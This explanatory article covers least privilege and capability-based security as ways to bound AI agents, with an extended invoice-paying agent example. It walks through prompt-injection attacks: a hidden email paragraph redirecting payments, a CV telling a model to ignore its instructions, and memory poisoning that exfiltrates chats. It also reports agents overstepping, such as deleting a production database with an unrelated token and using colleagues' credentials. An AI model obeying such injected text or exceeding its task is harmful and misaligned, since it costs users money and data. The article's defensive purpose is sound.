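# Least privilege and capability-based security for bounding AI agents

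## What it means to limit a program's authority

In computer security, least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. It goes back to operating-system research in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one machine and a bug in one person's program could destroy another person's files. Capability-based security is a way of building systems that follow this principle. Programs in these systems get access through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that one program passes to another one at a time. Both ideas have drawn new interest since companies began to run language models as agents, programs that read mail, change files and move money on someone's behalf.

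### Who may do what to which object

Protection mechanisms first served to keep the users of a shared computer from harming each other, through malice or by mistake. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pointed out that the same reasons apply just as strongly between programs, and he gave the subject its standard picture, the access matrix. Each row stands for a program (strictly for a "domain", the context that gives a running program its powers). Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists what that program may do to that object. An invented office with three programs might have this matrix:

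| | Inbox | Ledger | Supplier list | Bookkeeping program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | | | |
| Bookkeeping program | | read, write | read | |
| Report program | | read | read | call |

The bookkeeping program has both a row and a column because programs can also be objects, and the report program may call this one. When the report program tries to read the ledger, the software that manages files looks up the cell for that program and file, finds "read" and allows it. An attempt to write fails because the cell doesn't contain "write".

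Most cells of a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole grid is impractical. It can be split into columns, with each column kept alongside its object. The ledger then has an access control list with two entries, one for the bookkeeping program and one for the report program. Splitting the matrix into rows instead gives each program a capability list of everything it can reach. The two arrangements hold the same information at any one moment. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue, against a common view, that they are not equivalent once programs start, stop and pass access around.

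Simple questions about access are also hard to answer because permissions can change. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a user called O'Hara and a file X. Whether O'Hara could ever access X depends on his own cell, on whether he may edit that cell, on whether he may edit the rule about who edits it, and so on up.

A matrix has no effect unless something enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. The simplest guard they describe is hardware between the processor and the memory. A register holds a starting address and a length, and the hardware refuses every memory reference outside that range. Ordinary programs cannot change the register, since a program that could would be able to give itself more memory.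 Security engineers call such a guard a reference monitor or an enforcement point. It must see every request, and the programs it controls must not be able to bypass or alter it.

### Eight principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder had little confidence in protection mechanisms because testers kept breaking into general-purpose systems and nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The best known is least privilege, the principle that programs and users should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

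"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) justifies least privilege mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, which can happen without an attacker. A bug in a program that has no access to the payroll can't corrupt it. Least privilege also reduces interactions among privileged programs, and so the chances for someone to use a privilege in a way nobody intended. It leaves less to audit when someone suspects misuse. If only three of two hundred programs can write to the ledger, a person tracing a false entry has three programs to examine. The paper gives the military's need-to-know rule as an example of the same idea outside computing.

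The other seven principles are these:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless some rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as in normal running.
- Open design: depend on keys and passwords, never on the attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works.
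- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys and give them to different holders.
- Least common mechanism: let users share as little machinery as possible, since information can leak through whatever they share.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to limit any program by listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a list of what is permitted usually shuts out something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden lets something through, and nobody may ever notice in normal use.

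Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their eight design principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, so the designer should review the design carefully. For example, a company may knowingly give its backup program read access to every file if someone has thought about what happens if it goes wrong.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on. The lack of complete mediation weakens least privilege, because limiting a program's permissions does little if some of its requests are never checked.

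### Permission, authority and ambient authority

In the office matrix, the report program has no "write" permission for the ledger, but it can call the bookkeeping program, which does. If the bookkeeping program posts any correction it receives, the report program can change every figure in the ledger by sending corrections, so it has the authority to change the ledger without having the permission.

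*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover what the program may do directly, while authority covers every effect it can bring about, including effects that depend on other programs' cooperation. Suppose a report program can send corrections to a bookkeeping program. If programmers change the bookkeeping program to accept a correction only with a matching receipt, the permissions in the access matrix stay the same, but the report program's authority shrinks considerably. Determining a program's authority therefore requires knowing both the permissions and something about how neighbouring programs behave. Without that knowledge, one can assume that every program passes on whatever it can, and trace all the chains through the matrix. This gives a safe upper bound, though often one far above the program's actual authority.

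Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and they thought the difference was enormous. Least authority is the more demanding reading, and it is the one that matters for AI agents because they do almost everything by getting other programs to act.

On most computers a program's row in the matrix comes from the account it runs under. Miller and Shapiro's example is Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the desktop systems of 2003 it ran with everything its user could do, so it could search the user's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any rule of the operating system. (Phone systems such as Android have since walled apps off from each other's files.)

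This kind of power is called ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user." They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for any visitor deemed worthy. Unix operating systems work this way when a program opens a file. The program supplies the file's name without choosing a credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. The system can therefore identify the account, but not on whose behalf or for what purpose the program is opening the file.

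### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. To make an agent, a developer adds tools and credentials. Tools are functions outside the model, such as "read this file" or "send this payment". Credentials are passwords and keys that other systems accept as proof that the caller may use those systems. Ordinary software gives the model the user's task and a description of the tools, and the model produces either an answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it with the credentials, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is done.

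Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of a language model and conventional software, to which the old security principles still apply. The conventional software is useful here because it can include an enforcement point that checks the model's request before the tool runs. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats any program it runs. Security then holds if the enforcement point blocks a forbidden request, even though the model made it.

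In practice, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Add-ons can make this excess access worse. In the family of agents that *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) covers, an add-on that needs one configuration file gains the right to read every file the agent can reach.

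Such generous access would matter less if the model's choice of action were reliable. There are three reasons not to rely on it.

Models make mistakes. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran into mismatched credentials in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It did so with an access token from a file unrelated to its task.

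Outsiders can also steer the model through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in outside material and wrongly treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's order and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Training the model and labelling outside text with warnings make attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks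 the weakness may never go away entirely. He advises planning for the case in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case of this attack, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document could get into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image.

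The remaining problem is that an agent may do more than the user asked, even when there is no attacker and it has understood the goal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, each with a trap for an agent that goes too far. In one, the user wants a folder of five files tidied. Two of the files are junk, but another holds the only copy of the live system's passwords, and three of the four products deleted it. Over about 7,500 runs, the three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model they used. The fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5%. Because every request contained a trap, these rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday work.

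Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from real coding sessions and found milder averages. In 900 trials, their three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, where 1 is the least concerning. The situation affected the results more than the choice of model did. When an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 trials out of 100, while the rates across all scenarios and models ranged from 1 to 94%. The results also depend partly on how overreach is defined. *OverAct* (2026) counts any step beyond what the user's words explicitly entail, but notes that the user might have welcomed some of those steps.

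Telling an agent where to stop helps but does not always work. When Qu and colleagues stated the scope explicitly in the request, one product, Claude Code, never overstepped it; without the statement, it did so in 17.1% of matched cases. When Lim and Neo added a written ban on getting around file protections, two of their models stopped doing so completely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued.

### The invoice agent

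Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has three tools: `read_mail` fetches messages from the company inbox, `read_files` fetches documents, and `send_money(recipient, amount)` makes a payment. All three run on the finance director's account, so the agent has the director's whole row of permissions in the access matrix.

On an ordinary day, an invoice for €1,250 arrives, and the agent confirms that the amount matches the order in the files and pays it. Then a message arrives that looks like a supplier's reminder. It has an extra paragraph below the signature, in white text on a white background, with a claim that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to find the largest unpaid invoice in the finance folder and pay that amount today into the account given.

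`read_mail` puts this paragraph into the same text as the director's instructions. If the model follows the paragraph, it requests `read_files`, finds an unpaid bill for €84,000, and then requests `send_money` with that amount and the attacker's account. The file server and the bank each check the request they receive and approve it, because the finance director is allowed to read those files and make that payment. The attacker has no password and does not need to know how much the company owes. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when one party induces it to misuse authority that it holds from another.

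A well-trained model may ignore the hidden paragraph, but the attacker can reword it and try again. The company could also lose money without an attacker. The agent could misread a decimal point and pay €125,000 on the €1,250 invoice, or, when the director asks it to settle one overdue bill, settle all of them, including one that the company disputes. The director's account permits all of these payments.

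The job needs far less than that. The agent has to read incoming invoices and the orders they refer to, and pay known suppliers what the company owes them. David C passes on a simple rule for limiting an agent's access, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger cannot pay money out of the company's account, so an agent that has read a stranger's email could not do so either. This rule would be safe, but it would stop the invoice agent from paying any invoices, because they all come from outside. The agent has to keep a payment tool after reading mail that nobody can vouch for, so the company must decide which payments the tool will accept.

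## Capabilities, references that both name a thing and permit its use

The invoice agent's `send_money` tool takes an account number and an amount. Anyone can write an account number in an email, but the permission to pay into it comes from the finance director's account. The attack works because the name and the permission arrive separately. A capability combines the two, so a program can name only the things it is allowed to use.

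Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's survey of capability systems. They were designing a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system that runs several people's computations at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not change it. The supervisor keeps the list, and the program refers to an entry by its position, as in "write to the object in entry 3". A program gains nothing by guessing numbers, because a number can refer only to what the supervisor has put at that position in the program's own list.

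A computation could also start another one with a shorter list of capabilities, so that unfinished code could be tested without risking its author's files. It could also call a shared routine that had its own list, passing it one capability with the call. Eleven years later, a compiler on a system without this feature destroyed a company's billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story, which Hardy describes as nearly true. It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The staff also wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file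 called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

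Nobody had broken an access rule. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but had only supplied a file name, which every user was allowed to do. The compiler had permission to write to BILL.

Hardy considers what checks the compiler's programmers could have added. If the compiler had refused every file outside the user's own directory, it would have blocked people with good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers couldn't have made it refuse files in SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name yet when they wrote the code. Such a check might also have blocked users with legitimate access to files there. To refuse BILL by name, they would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until someone granted the licence, and to foresee the trouble, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes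 a file.

Narrower permissions would not have been enough. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to STAT, the least it needed for the statistics, BILL would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access control lists don't solve the problem, and the STAT example shows why. STAT's list has to let the compiler write to the file, so it allows the write whether the compiler is recording statistics or saving a user's output.

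Tymshare's fix was a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. The compiler could now open the output file with the user's authority, so a request to write the output to BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to that file without handling a file name. A user who has no write capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler can also keep its two jobs separate by using one capability for statistics and the other for output.

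An open file in Unix is close to a capability. If a user types `compile program > results`, the command shell opens `results` with the user's permissions and gives the compiler the open file. With `compile program -o results`, the compiler gets only a name and opens the file with whatever permissions it has. Shapiro (2004) lists open Unix files as an example of capabilities. Miller and colleagues call them only nearly equivalent to capabilities, because Unix still uses access lists to control the channels through which programs pass open files to each other.

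Miller and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities don't make careless programs safe. A program that collects capabilities and tries each one until one works is still easy to trick into misusing them.

### How references spread

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the object-capability model. Here everything is an object, whether it is a file, a running program or a small piece of code, and an object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. It can come to hold a reference in four ways:

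- Initial conditions: some references exist when the system starts.
- Creation: an object that creates another gets the first reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator can equip the new object with references that the creator already holds.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

These rules limit how far access can spread. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, the groups stay unconnected however long the system runs. A new object joins its creator's group, and endowment gives it references only to things already in that group. An introduction connects two objects that were both already connected to the introducer, so they were already in the same group. Miller's heading for this result is "Only Connectivity Begets Connectivity".

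If a chain of references connects a program to a resource, whether the program could ever hold a reference to that resource depends on the objects along the chain. Suppose the invoice agent uses a small program to convert attachments into text. The agent holds references to this converter and to the bank connection, while the converter holds only the attachment. The agent could pass its bank reference to the converter, but the converter can't take it. Whether the converter could ever hold the bank connection therefore depends on the agent, even if the converter's code is hostile. But if the converter returns text that persuades the agent to pay someone, it has authority over the company's money without any permission to use the bank.

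Ordinary programming languages come close to this model. Bill Frantz, defending Miller and colleagues on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, gave the example of Java, whose references already behave as capabilities but whose standard library also has classes that open files and network connections for any program that calls them. Without those classes, a program could reach only what it created or received. In E, the language Miller presents in his dissertation, whoever starts a program decides whether to give it access to the file system.

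### KeyKOS and EROS

Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on capabilities. Programs used them to reach directories and other familiar facilities. The developers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but according to Hardy, their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several mechanisms for naming and protecting things. He also calls the performance excellent, though he was the company's senior architect and gives no measurements.

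KeyKOS could also run a program that its user did not trust. A component called a factory made a new copy of the program with a controlled set of references. If none of these led outside, the copy could work on private data but had nowhere to send it. Other KeyKOS capabilities rationed processor time and storage.

EROS, which Shapiro helped build in the 1990s, applied the same approach down to the level of memory pages and processes. It also saved the state of running programs automatically, so they could resume after a restart with the same capabilities. Shapiro describes its access model as decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether the system can enforce a given policy. Someone can therefore compute the answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever read file X. Shapiro also reports a proof that the EROS design for confining programs works. The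 proof did not cover the code, where a mistake could still break the confinement. Researchers later verified the code of another capability system, seL4.

### Three objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* answers three common objections, and the answers are not equally strong.

Miller and colleagues reject the equivalence objection, which holds that the choice between access lists and capability lists hardly matters because both record the same access matrix. They argue that the matrix is a snapshot that leaves out how access changes. An access list has to name the programs it admits, and programs need a separate set of names for the objects. A capability needs neither because it links the program directly to the object. Systems with access lists also tend to treat all of a person's programs as one account, since updating every list as programs start and stop would be very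 difficult.

Jerry Leichter objected on the same mailing list that Miller and colleagues allow capabilities clever extensions but don't allow access lists any. He recalled that VMS, an operating system from the 1970s, could combine an object's own list with others, including one for the running program. Frantz answered that object capabilities were not an extension, since working systems had used them since the 1970s. Frantz is right about the history, but Leichter has a point, because access rules can distinguish one program from another if each has its own account, as apps do on Android. The original paper's comparison table marks only one property as impossible for access lists, that naming an object always conveys permission to use it. That is the property that would have protected Tymshare's billing file, so the reply succeeds, but on narrower grounds than the paper claims.

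The confinement objection is that anyone who holds a capability can pass it on, so nobody can stop access from spreading. In its best-known version, from Boebert in 1984, programs at a secret level may read public files but not write to them. A public program has a capability to write to a public file and stores it in that file. A secret program then reads the file and uses the capability to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if capabilities can go wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so a secret program can read the file's data but not take a capability from it. A formal proof supports their reply for systems that control the transfer of data and capabilities separately.

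The reply doesn't automatically cover systems in which a capability is just a string of characters, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. That exception is important for AI agents because many online services accept a long secret token or link from anyone who presents it. If such a token appears in the text that a language model reads, the model can copy it into an email like any other string. Software can prevent this by keeping the token outside the model and giving the model only a label for it.

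One objection to capabilities is that nobody can take one away from a program that already holds it. Miller and colleagues accept this but show that it does little harm. The owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary that forwards messages to the real object, and later stop the forwarding, which leaves the recipient with a reference that does nothing. The owner has to set this up before handing anything over, whereas an administrator can delete an entry from an access list without having planned for it.

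In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Gutmann dismissed the whole paper by Miller and colleagues, arguing that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth. KeyKOS and EROS are a partial answer because both were working systems, but they don't show that capabilities would suit a large organisation with thousands of users and a lot of old software.

### Why access lists prevailed

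Access lists became the commercial norm anyway, and part of their appeal is that they are easy to administer. According to Miller and colleagues, this appeal depends on being able to list the subjects and reason about them, which is easy when they are people. An auditor checking who may open the payroll can read one list, but in a capability system the auditor has to trace references through running programs. The objections about confinement and revocation also held back capabilities, because researchers cited them as reasons to avoid capabilities or to add further checks.

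Existing software probably mattered at least as much. Programs written for ordinary systems open files by name, so running them on a pure capability system means either rewriting them or emulating the old way of opening files. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages."

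The administrative case is weaker for AI agents. A company may start hundreds of them a day, each for a single task, and no administrator knows them individually. What each agent needs depends on its task, and the software that starts the agent can take that into account.

### A capability for invoice 417

Suppose invoice 417 arrives, for €1,250. Ordinary bookkeeping software, with no language model in it, finds the matching order and takes the supplier's bank account from the company's own records. It then creates a payment capability:

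```python
def make_payment(bank, payee, ceiling):
    remaining = ceiling

    def pay(amount):
        nonlocal remaining
        if amount <= 0 or amount > remaining:
            raise PermissionError("outside the limit")
        remaining -= amount
        bank.transfer(payee, amount)

    return pay

pay_417 = make_payment(bank, supplier_account, 1250)
```

The bookkeeping software holds the connection to the bank. The agent gets `pay_417` instead of `send_money`, and can read this invoice and its order. It can choose an amount but cannot specify a recipient. The code subtracts each payment from the amount remaining, because otherwise the agent could pay €1,250 repeatedly.

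The model writes the label `pay_417` and never holds the Python function itself. The software around it looks up the label among the capabilities this agent holds, just as Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor looked up entry 3. If the model writes `pay_418` and the agent has no such entry, the software makes no payment, because writing a label does not by itself authorize one.

The original attack now fails because this agent cannot read the other invoices or enter the attacker's account number. If it misreads a decimal point and asks to pay €125,000, the code rejects the request. The agent can still wrongly pay the real supplier up to €1,250, perhaps for goods that never arrived.

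This depends on where the payee and the ceiling come from. If the bookkeeping software copied the bank details from the email, an attacker could put a false account number on the invoice and receive a valid capability. An attacker who can change the supplier records could also redirect the payment. The company must protect those records and the code that creates capabilities, but it no longer has to trust the model to choose the payee.

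### Whether prompt injection is a confused-deputy problem

Security researchers often describe prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls language-model agents "confused deputies by construction". The comparison fits the original invoice agent quite well. Like the Tymshare user, the attacker cannot access the thing they want to affect but can send input to a program that can. The program makes the request, and every access check approves it.

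Prompt injection differs from the confused deputy problem in what the deputy is trying to do. Tymshare's compiler was doing what its programmers intended, which was to write debugging output to the file the user named. The problem was that the user supplied only a name. Had the user supplied a capability instead, the same code would have been safe. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text changes what the model tries to do, and replacing names with capabilities does not undo that change.

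Suppose the agent holds `pay_417` and `pay_418`, and the director has told it to leave invoice 418 unpaid until the supplier replaces some damaged goods. An email from that supplier contains a hidden line claiming that the replacements have arrived and the director wants the bill paid today. If the agent acts on this claim, it uses `pay_418`. The payment goes to the right supplier and is within the ceiling, so the mistake doesn't come from a misleading name, but the company has still paid a bill it was disputing.

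Capabilities therefore limit the harm a manipulated model can do, but they do not correct its judgment. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation for their system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, where outside text can influence the agent but cannot make it act beyond its capabilities.

A compiler can safely hold several capabilities because its code uses each for a fixed purpose. Giving them to an agent is riskier, because the company should assume that outside text could lead the model to use any capability it holds. If an agent holds capabilities to pay forty invoices worth €200,000 in total, a manipulated run could pay out all €200,000 at the wrong time, though only to real suppliers. Starting a separate agent for each invoice, with only that invoice's capability, limits each manipulated run to one invoice. This only helps if the agents can't steer each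 other through shared memory or messages.

Iyer and Babu's own defence hides risky tools from the model until trusted evidence shows that their use is authorised. They state that it does not prevent misuse after that point or stop the model from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool. Fixing the payee inside the capability partly addresses this, because the model no longer supplies the most dangerous argument.

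### Two designs from 2026

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working system for agents that change while they run, such as by writing new tools or starting other agents. Its central rule is that gaining a new way to request an action does not give an agent permission to perform it. Each capability identifies a resource and a set of rights, and records who issued it and who holds it. It can also have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. An agent can narrow a capability when passing it on, but cannot widen it.

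Before an action goes ahead, the software around the model checks that the agent is still running and holds a suitable capability. The action must also fall within the agent's budget and any limit set for the current task, and either a fixed policy or a person must approve it. Every check must succeed, so a person's approval cannot replace a missing capability. Separate checks govern where sensitive information may go.

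Agent libOS, however, is not a pure object-capability system. As Zhang describes the check, the software searches all the capabilities the agent holds for a match, and the agent does not select one for each request. An agent with two jobs could then use access meant for one while doing the other, much as Tymshare's compiler did. The task limits reduce this risk, but they would not prevent it if both jobs belonged to the same task.

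Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks. All succeeded, and 119 checks found no unauthorised effects or wrongly refused actions. Zhang also did 42 runs with a real language model. Twelve followed a standard set of workflows, and all were safe and completed the work. The other thirty compared two ways of showing tools to the model, and 13 of 15 runs were fully correct with each. These samples are small, and even if the twelve workflow runs were a random sample of ordinary use, twelve successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. Zhang says the results describe the tested configuration and does not claim to have eliminated prompt injection. Some external tool servers also run as ordinary programs under the host computer's account, so their code has that account's ambient authority.

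The other design, which is mainly a proposal, concerns the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A server lists its tools, giving the name, description and accepted inputs of each. When a client and server connect, they also perform what the protocol calls "capability negotiation", but "capability" there means a feature they support, not an unforgeable reference.

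*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes adding capability-based access control to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as one of four layers of defence. The others would verify where tools come from, track how information moves and enforce policies while the agent runs. Acharya and Gupta sorted known attacks into 23 types and found that no existing defence covered more than 34% of them. They estimate that their own design would cover 91%, but call that figure theoretical. It is the share of attack types the design is meant to address, and does not measure how often the design would stop an attack.

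A company could use the idea without waiting for the full design. A server can already list a tool that pays invoice 417 and takes only an amount as input. The server itself would have to enforce the payee and the maximum amount, and prevent other agents from calling the tool.

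## Passing on less authority than one holds

The invoice agent may ask another program to translate a Polish invoice, or a second agent to compare forty delivery notes with forty orders. The helper needs some access, but not to the bank connection. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability or credential from one's own and passing on the weaker one. If every program in a chain can only attenuate, authority never grows along the chain, so the first grant limits all later ones.

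*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways in which a program with access to a service can give someone else limited access. The program can forward only acceptable requests, ask the service to issue a narrower credential, or make the narrower credential itself without contacting the service. Object-capability systems mostly forward requests, and web services mostly issue new credentials. A macaroon is a credential that any holder can narrow in this third way.

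### Facets, caretakers and membranes

A facet exposes some of an object's methods and hides the rest. This Python code creates a ledger with two facets, one for reading and one for adding entries:

```python
def make_ledger():
    entries = []

    def read():
        return list(entries)

    def post(entry):
        entries.append(entry)

    return read, post

read_ledger, post_to_ledger = make_ledger()
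```

The report program gets `read_ledger`, and the bookkeeping program gets both functions.

A facet can easily give away more authority than its author intended. In *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, a lecture for software developers, Van Cutsem gives the example of a message log that one module should only be able to read. In the first version, `read` returns the log's internal list, so the module can empty the log by setting the list's length to zero. Returning a copy fixes this, as `list(entries)` does above. The protection also depends on the programming language. Ordinary JavaScript lets a module overwrite another object's methods, and Python lets code extract the variables hidden inside a function. Van Cutsem recommends Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language that blocks such attacks. In Python, the ledger would have to run in a separate process.

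A caretaker adds an off switch. It is the forwarding intermediary that makes capabilities revocable, and Redell described it in 1974. Miller and Shapiro give a version that looks roughly like this in Python:

```python
def make_caretaker(target):
    def forward(*args):
        if target is None:
            raise PermissionError("access withdrawn")
        return target(*args)

    def revoke():
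        nonlocal target
        target = None

    return forward, revoke

pay_helper, cancel = make_caretaker(pay_417)
```

The software that runs the invoice agent gives `pay_helper` to the helper and keeps `cancel`, so it can end the helper's access at any time. In *Expressing Security Constraints Using Capabilities*, Miller treats this as attenuation in time.

Calling `cancel()` doesn't change the access matrix. The helper never had permission to use `pay_417`, only permission to use the caretaker, which it keeps. Miller and Shapiro use this to explain why researchers kept claiming, long after 1974, that capability systems could not revoke access. In their account, the researchers analysed permissions and ignored what the programs in between do. Investigators can make the same mistake if they rely on the list that Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984, which shows a security officer every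 program with permission to access a compromised object. The helper would be missing from that list because its access runs through a caretaker.

A caretaker covers only one object. Suppose a helper has revocable access to the order archive and calls `find(417)`, which returns an order object with its own methods. The caretaker passes this object through unwrapped, so the helper can keep using it after its access to the archive is revoked. A membrane wraps every object that crosses it, including objects that the wrapped ones later return, so they can all be revoked at once. According to Van Cutsem, Firefox uses membranes to separate websites from the browser's privileged code, and the design tool Figma has used them to contain third-party plugins.

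Even a membrane cannot take back plain data such as text and numbers. Once an agent has read an order, the order's contents are in its model's context, and revoking access only prevents the agent from reading more.

### How a macaroon works

Facets and caretakers need a running program between the helper and the resource. A macaroon is instead a string of data that can travel between companies, and the service that issued it checks it on arrival. It is a bearer credential, like a web cookie, so whoever presents it can use it. It also carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service accepts a request only if every caveat holds.

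Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or work back from the code to the key. The service that creates the macaroon chooses a secret root key $K$ and a public identifier $id$, and computes the first signature. Each caveat $c_i$ then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

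$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Suppose the company's payment service issues a macaroon to the bookkeeping software, which adds a payee and an amount for invoice 417 and passes it to the software that runs the invoice agent. That software adds a deadline before giving it to a helper:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "mandate 7301")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = supplier 88")
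s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 1250")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-10-31 17:00")
```

The helper receives the identifier, the three caveats in readable form, and `s3`. It doesn't receive `s0`, `s1` or `s2`.

The helper can add a fourth caveat, such as limiting the credential to one computer, without contacting the payment service or getting its permission. The only key it needs is `s3`.

The helper cannot remove the deadline. A macaroon with only the first two caveats must end in the signature `s2`, which the helper cannot compute from `s3`. Changing the amount to €125,000 would require `s1`, because the new signature is computed from it. The helper can add `amount <= 125000` at the end and the macaroon will be valid, but the original limit still applies.

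When the helper asks for a payment, the payment service finds $K$ from the identifier, recomputes the chain with the presented caveats, and compares the result with the signature. If they match, nobody has removed or altered a caveat. The service then checks that the payee, amount and time of the request satisfy all three caveats.

Birgisson and colleagues argue that macaroons are secure if HMAC is, and they report that López-Alt, who studied macaroons formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), completed proofs for three constructions. The proofs assume that the earlier signatures stay secret. If the agent's software writes `s2` to a log file, anyone who reads the log can make a macaroon without the deadline.

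The amount caveat applies to each request separately, unlike the ceiling in `pay_417`, so a helper could pay €1,250 several times before the deadline unless the payment service also keeps a running total.

### Conditions that someone else must confirm

In the last section, a supplier's email falsely claimed that replacement goods had arrived, and the agent paid the disputed invoice 418 with a capability it legitimately held. A macaroon can make the warehouse's confirmation a condition of payment. Birgisson and colleagues call such a condition a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation.

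The bookkeeping software chooses a fresh random key. It encrypts this key, together with the condition "goods for order 418 accepted", so that only the warehouse system can read them. It also encrypts the key with the macaroon's current signature, which the payment service can recompute. It then puts both encrypted pieces in the caveat.

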